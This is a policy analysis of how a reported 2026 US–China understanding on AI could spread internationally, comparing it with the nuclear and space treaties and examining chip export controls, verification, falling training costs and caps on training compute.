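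Six governments can do little about frontier AI if the countries that build it stay away, but three of the leading American companies made the promise themselves. A company can test its models and report incidents whether or not the US president approves of global rules. The alerts could also reach governments outside the US–China channel. Compliance is entirely voluntary, however, and any of the companies can stop when it becomes inconvenient.

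On 23 November, four days after Shenzhen, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight to back it up. The timetable is very short, given that the Outer Space Treaty took more than three years from the first promises to signature, with both superpowers in favour. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor would have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The American request to the G20 also conflicts directly with the idea of new oversight.

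Governments could begin in an existing UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution that created it provided for a first session in Geneva in July 2026 and a second in New York in 2027. The chairs summarise the discussion, so no government has to accept a text it dislikes. The General Assembly limited the dialogue to non-military uses. A country that wanted to ask Trump and Xi what they had agreed about human involvement in war would need another forum, such as the separate UN discussions on military AI that the United States voted against in 2025.

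### Canada, the EU, India, Brazil and Africa

Most of the positions other governments have taken on rule-making by a few powers predate the Shenzhen meeting. These governments disagree about what should replace such rule-making.

Canada has been the most direct. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney argued that middle powers had to act together because countries without a seat at the table would end up on the menu. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the dominant powers and the largest cloud computing companies. Canada also signed the Paris Call, which is consistent with this position. But it depends on the United States for most of its trade and much of its defence, so it has less freedom to refuse an American rule than Carney's speech might suggest.

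The European Union has passed its own law, the AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Many of these companies are based in the United States and China, which had no part in writing the Act. The Act does not bind either country, and companies can avoid it by staying out of the European market, though few large developers want to. The EU did not need a summit to gain these powers. However, the Act does not cover military AI, so European governments have no comparable law to set against what Trump and Xi may have agreed in Shenzhen.

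India wants rules that more countries help to write. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI with human oversight, safety by design and a ban on using the technology for terrorism. Three months later India hosted the New Delhi summit, where more than eighty countries endorsed a declaration. The United States and China both endorsed it, despite Kratsios's remarks, because everything in it was voluntary.

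Brazil puts more weight on the UN. When it chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025, the group's leaders issued a statement, supported by China, Russia and India, calling for AI governance with the UN at its centre. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the New Delhi summit that when a few control the algorithms and the digital infrastructure, the result is domination rather than innovation. He had American companies in mind as much as governments. A US–China agreement would not reassure him about either, because most of those algorithms and much of the infrastructure are owned in those two countries.

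African governments have talked more about getting AI than about restricting it. In April 2025 nearly fifty of them endorsed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for computing, data and training. A limit on the largest models would not affect a country with almost no advanced chips today. Such a country faces the danger the equatorial states described in 1976, that others will settle the terms of access while it lacks the means to take part. A rule against selling chips to outsiders would affect it long before a rule on superintelligence did.

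These governments object to having no part in deciding what human control of weapons means, but they have little reason to object to the principle. More than 160 countries have voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in which human control is a central concern. Trump and Xi could easily address part of the objection by publishing what they agreed and inviting comments, but so far they have not published even the wording.

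### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump is due to host the G20 leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. AsiaOne reports that he and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, so they will have less time for AI. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

The G20 summit would be the first chance for the two presidents to put the Shenzhen understanding to a larger group in person. Other members include India, Brazil, Russia, Japan, the EU and the African Union. A sentence on human involvement in military decisions would need no new body, so it would not conflict with the American request. The G20 endorsed the OECD's AI principles this way in 2019, with the support of China and Russia. But the G20 works by consensus, Russia has resisted much weaker language at the UN,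 and the group does not usually deal with military questions.

As host, the United States also has a good deal of control over the agenda and the guest list. In December 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio named fewer regulations, secure energy supplies and new technology as the themes of the American presidency. He also announced that the United States would not invite South Africa, the only African country that is a G20 member in its own right.

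## Whether a summit agreement on AI could follow the nuclear or space route

Countries adopted the space rules mostly by choice and the nuclear rules partly under American pressure. An AI agreement could spread in either way if conditions today are similar enough. The comparison should treat frontier AI and military AI separately, because only a few countries can build the most capable models, while dozens can put AI in a weapon.

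| | Space, 1967 | Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Frontier AI, 2026 | Military AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States able to act | Three had launched satellites | Five had tested weapons, and others had the industry to follow | The US and China lead | Dozens |
| Scarce input | Large rockets | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | None that suppliers control |
| What others can see | Launches, but not payloads | Tests, but not every hidden plant | Large data centres, but not what they compute | Very little |
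| Offer to outsiders | Equal rights, and compensation for damage | Reactor technology, and restraint by neighbours | Chips and models, mostly on American terms | None yet |
| Drafters' own duties | The same as everyone's | No transfers of weapons, and talks on disarmament | None agreed | An unpublished understanding |

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that software is much harder to detect than a reactor, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful anyway, partly because nuclear failures show what to avoid.

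One such failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. If they are right, China has little reason to accept a rule that would preserve an American lead in AI.

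Other writers treat the nuclear regime as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive, has called for "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

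An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that AI chips, like nuclear material, are a scarce physical input, but argues that AI lacks the sharp division between civil and military programmes found in nuclear technology. This is a good objection to controls on who may use a model, since the same model can write software for a hospital or an army. It is weaker against limits on training, because a country can use AI without training a frontier model, just as it can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium.

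AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear analogy inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* favours using "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to prepare defences. The history of the bomb also supports non-proliferation of AI less than it seems to, because few governments will decide against AI. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against them.

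### How many countries can act

Building frontier AI costs more than most governments could spend on it. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI* by the research group Epoch AI.

Staying some way behind the leaders costs far less than keeping up with them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) report that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on computing for research and development over twelve months. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. Dozens of governments could afford the smaller sums. A rule made by the United States and China could therefore cover the frontier at first, but many more countries would soon have to adopt it to keep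 a particular dangerous capability from spreading.

For military AI, that point has already passed. Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Turkey and Iran all make drones, and target-recognition software can run on cheap commercial chips. A government that accepted strict limits on military AI today might have to give up weapons it was using in a war, whereas most states in 1967 gave up weapons in orbit that they could not have built.

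### Chips and the American rules on them

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, and fewer companies can supply them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make almost all advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC also controls most of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Three firms make that memory, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI found that four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 per cent of this packaging capacity and memory in 2025.

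No single country controls the whole chip supply chain, but American law covers most of it. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can fall under US export controls if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories depend on American machines, so TSMC needs American permission to send advanced chips to China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, extended this method to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The Bureau's rules legally bind companies and put pressure on foreign governments, which have no duty to adopt them.

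Until recently the controls had a large gap. Chinese companies needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for use outside China, but they could rent computing power from other companies' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated the licence requirement in guidance in May. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed an interim rule to close the gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

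The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores almost 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The rule also covers chips already abroad if they change hands or their owner starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

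The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the department thinks buyers there might pass them on to China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters can receive the chips in those five countries without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American company may therefore be able to equip a data centre in São Paulo without the permission from Washington that a Brazilian competitor needs.

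Chip controls differ from nuclear supply controls because their main target is China, which would have to draft any AI agreement with the United States. The Soviet Union joined the United States in the London talks that set conditions for nuclear sales. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chip controls among the disputes they left unresolved.

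American policy has also changed often enough to make the controls look negotiable. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips like Nvidia's H200. The H200 is still the most advanced chip that China may buy, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne. He thought China was probably many years behind. China is certainly still vulnerable to disruptions in chip supply, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts its exposure at 2.7 times that of the United States. But every new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, and once Huawei can make enough chips to export, the United States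 will no longer be able to set the terms for everyone.

Open-weight models weaken the controls further, because a country that cannot buy many chips can still download a model that someone else has trained. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Once people have copied a model, no one can cut off their access to it the way a supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel. A chip embargo would still limit how many copies a country could run and whether it could train its own models.

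### What inspectors could find

Agreements between rivals usually need a way to detect cheating, since each side fears that it alone will keep the rules. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divided the problem for AI into three tasks: getting new chips into monitored facilities, stopping those facilities from breaking the rules, and finding chips that their owners have hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing.

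A data centre with computing capacity equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look odd on a building of that size. One equivalent to 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

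Researchers have traced only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips to a specific building. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million, but they could not rule out a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a government were hiding it.

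Inspectors could visit declared sites now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use and compares it with the IAEA's methods, though it needs many people and cannot watch a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the best technical tools do not work yet, but access to data centres can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some of which could make up for weaknesses in others.

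Export officials may get one useful tool sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes timing a chip's replies to servers in known places, which limits how far away it can be. Officials could then tell, without visiting the building, that a chip sold to Malaysia had left the country, but not what it was computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that even close monitoring of declared chips cannot rule out work in a secret data centre, a limit nuclear inspectors know from Iraq.

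These methods are almost useless for checking human involvement in military decisions. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Inspectors would need access to command posts and records that no army is likely to show a rival. The superpowers accepted a similar verification gap in the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit because they saw little to gain from putting bombs there. A promise on military AI could last for the same reason, but only while both governments would keep humans involved anyway.

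### What outsiders would gain and the drafters would give up

The closest thing to a worldwide offer on AI was the "diffusion" rule that Joe Biden's administration issued in January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Most other countries would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each, with more for approved companies, and could double that limit by signing an agreement with Washington. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models.

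Chip companies and many governments objected. Poland, an EU and NATO member, was in the middle group. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026. The rule's offer was weaker than that of the NPT, which promised many countries nuclear technology they did not have, because it asked countries to accept conditions for chips that many of them could already buy.

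An AI agreement could offer better terms, such as guaranteed access to chips, a share in safety research, or a warning when another country's AI system causes an accident that may spread. Nothing Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 included such an offer.

The two powers also have few obligations of their own. The American chip rules limit foreign buyers but do not limit how much computing American companies may use to train a model. Anyone who objected to the NPT's two classes of state could object to this more strongly, since the nuclear powers at least promised to negotiate on disarmament. The reported pledge on military AI is fairer in form because it would restrict the two countries that made it.

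### How long chip controls can last

Chip controls keep a dangerous capability from spreading only while training a model with that capability takes a great many chips. Suppose the cost of training to a given capability falls by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years it has fallen by a factor of *f*^*t*, so a hundredfold drop takes ln(100)/ln(*f*) years. If *f* is 3, that is about 4.2 years.

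According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. If a model costs $500 million to train today, a hundredfold fall in cost would bring the same capability down to $5 million, which a university or a wealthy criminal group could afford.

*f* is the product of two yearly factors. Better methods and data reduce the computing needed for a given capability, and cheaper chips reduce the price of that computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year.

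| Yearly fall in computing needed | *f*, including cheaper chips | Years until training costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low estimate) | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 14.9 | 1.7 |
| 50-fold (high estimate) | 74.5 | 1.1 |

These estimates are shaky. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a rate above even the high estimate. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured improvement appears only in very large training runs. For small runs, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with cheaper chips, that would make *f* about 2.3 and the wait at least 5.6 years. This slower progress would matter a great deal for terrorists and poor countries, because they would be training on a small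 scale.

The cost of a final training run also leaves out the experiments that come before it. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research computing for the final runs of the models it released. A country starting from nothing would have to pay for these experiments, but one that could learn from published work or copy a leading developer's outputs might skip many of them. Denain and Wu looked for this saving in the Chinese companies' accounts, but the evidence was inconclusive.

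*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. That drop reflects competition between sellers as well as cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The price of running a model determines how many people can afford to use one that already exists, so putting it into the formula would not show when a new country could train one.

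The cost of the largest training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, so chip controls may keep most countries from training the most powerful models for a long time while doing little to keep them from today's capabilities. A rule covering whichever models are currently the most powerful could therefore be enforced through chip controls for much longer than a rule against models that can help design a virus. Either way, governments have less time to agree on rules for AI than they had for nuclear weapons. The NPT entered into force more than eight years after the Irish resolution, and on the best guess here, the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall a hundredfold more than four times over in that period.

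### The pledge of human involvement in major military action

In Bessent's narrowest account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Which states this rule would bind, if any, would depend on how governments adopted it.

| Route | Whom it would bind | What must happen first | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty open to accession | States that join | The US and China publish a text, define its terms and ratify it | Either drafter, or 34 US senators; any state can stay out |
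| Chapter VII resolution | Every UN member | The Security Council finds a threat to the peace, and nine members vote in favour | The US, China, Russia, France or Britain |
| Custom | All states except persistent objectors | States generally keep humans involved and accept that the law requires it | The main users of military AI, by objecting or acting otherwise |
| Unilateral declaration | The state that makes it | A leader publicly promises to be legally bound | No foreign state, though domestic law may limit the leader |
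| Export conditions | Buyers that accept the terms | Sellers of weapons or military software add the condition | Rival sellers, and buyers with their own industry |

Declarations would be the quickest route. Trump and Xi could each publish the sentence and state that they intended it to be binding, much as the International Court of Justice found in 1974 that France had bound itself on nuclear tests. Trump would need approval from Congress if the promise counted as a significant limit on American forces. Britain and France could follow easily because they have already promised human control over the use of their nuclear weapons. If enough governments added that they considered this a legal duty, their declarations would also be evidence of customary international law.

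A treaty would give other countries something to join. Like the 1967 space treaty, it would not require most of them to give up anything they wanted, since few military leaders want software to start a war without their approval. Russia could refuse to join, and it could also veto a Security Council rule for all countries, as it vetoed the 2024 text on nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States might object too, because it has opposed weaker UN texts on autonomous weapons.

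Export conditions look less promising for AI than for reactors. The United States could require buyers of its armed drones to keep a person in charge of major attacks, but a buyer that disliked the condition could go to Turkey or China, or accept it and then install its own software.

This pledge could spread by the space route because it requires so little. A rule that a person must approve every target would protect civilians much more, but Russia, Israel and the United States would probably reject it immediately.

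### A cap on training compute

A cap on training compute would restrict the two countries that wrote it more than any others. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found four with a firm cap on the number of operations in a training run: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

Whether anyone could enforce the cap would depend largely on how high it was set. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 of them would need nearly ten months to reach 10^27 operations, and a facility of that size is hard to hide. A thousand chips would reach 10^24 in only 29 days, in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. The November export rule lets a data centre devote 760 chips to Chinese customers without a licence, and those could reach 10^24 in 38 days.

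A cap that starts high would also have to come down. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10^27 operations today will take 10^24 in three years. At the low estimate of twofold a year, that thousandfold fall would take about ten years.

| Route | Whom it would bind | What must happen first | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty open to accession | States that join | The US and China agree on a number, inspections and a way to lower the cap | Either drafter, or 34 US senators; any state can stay out |
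| Chapter VII resolution | Every UN member | The Security Council accepts that large training runs threaten the peace | The US, China, Russia, France or Britain |
| Custom | In practice, no one for many years | States with the chips to exceed the cap hold back because they think the law requires it | The US or China |
| Unilateral declaration | The state that makes it | The government gets the power to limit its own companies | Its legislature or courts |
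| Export conditions | Chip buyers, but not American companies at home | The Commerce Department adds a cap to its licences and finds a way to check it | Chip-producing allies, and China by selling its own chips |

Customary law is a poor fit. Most countries train nothing near 10^27 operations, but that is because they lack the chips, and a threshold that changes every few years hardly resembles a general rule of law. A declaration would be legally simple but politically difficult. An American president would probably need Congress to limit what private companies train, and neither country would want to stop first without a way to check on the other. Each could make its promise conditional on the other's, but working out the conditions would mean negotiating most of a treaty.

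The treaty would need an unusual clause that lets the parties tighten its cap without ratifying each change. Amendments to the NPT bind only the states that ratify them, and ratification would be far too slow for a cap that might have to fall tenfold a year. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has such a clause. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification. The United States and China would probably both demand a veto over such votes.

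A Security Council resolution could copy Resolution 1540 and require each government to ban companies and individuals from exceeding the cap without a state licence. The five permanent members might accept this more readily than a limit on themselves, because they could license their own projects. Other countries would have the same grievance as in 2004, and India would have good reason to repeat its complaint about nuclear apartheid.

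Export conditions could start soonest, because the Commerce Department already uses a numerical limit on computing power to decide which data centres need a licence. A cap written into chip licences would put pressure on Malaysia or Brazil within months. American companies would still be free to exceed the cap, so it would be fair only if the United States imposed an equal limit on them.

A treaty between the two powers, combined with export conditions for everyone else, would come closest to the nuclear route. But that route depended on each superpower restraining its own clients, as Coe and Vaynman argued. China would have to stop its companies from publishing models trained above the cap and refuse chips to countries that rejected it, at a time when those exports could win it support abroad. It has little reason to do either while American rules aim to exclude it as a customer.
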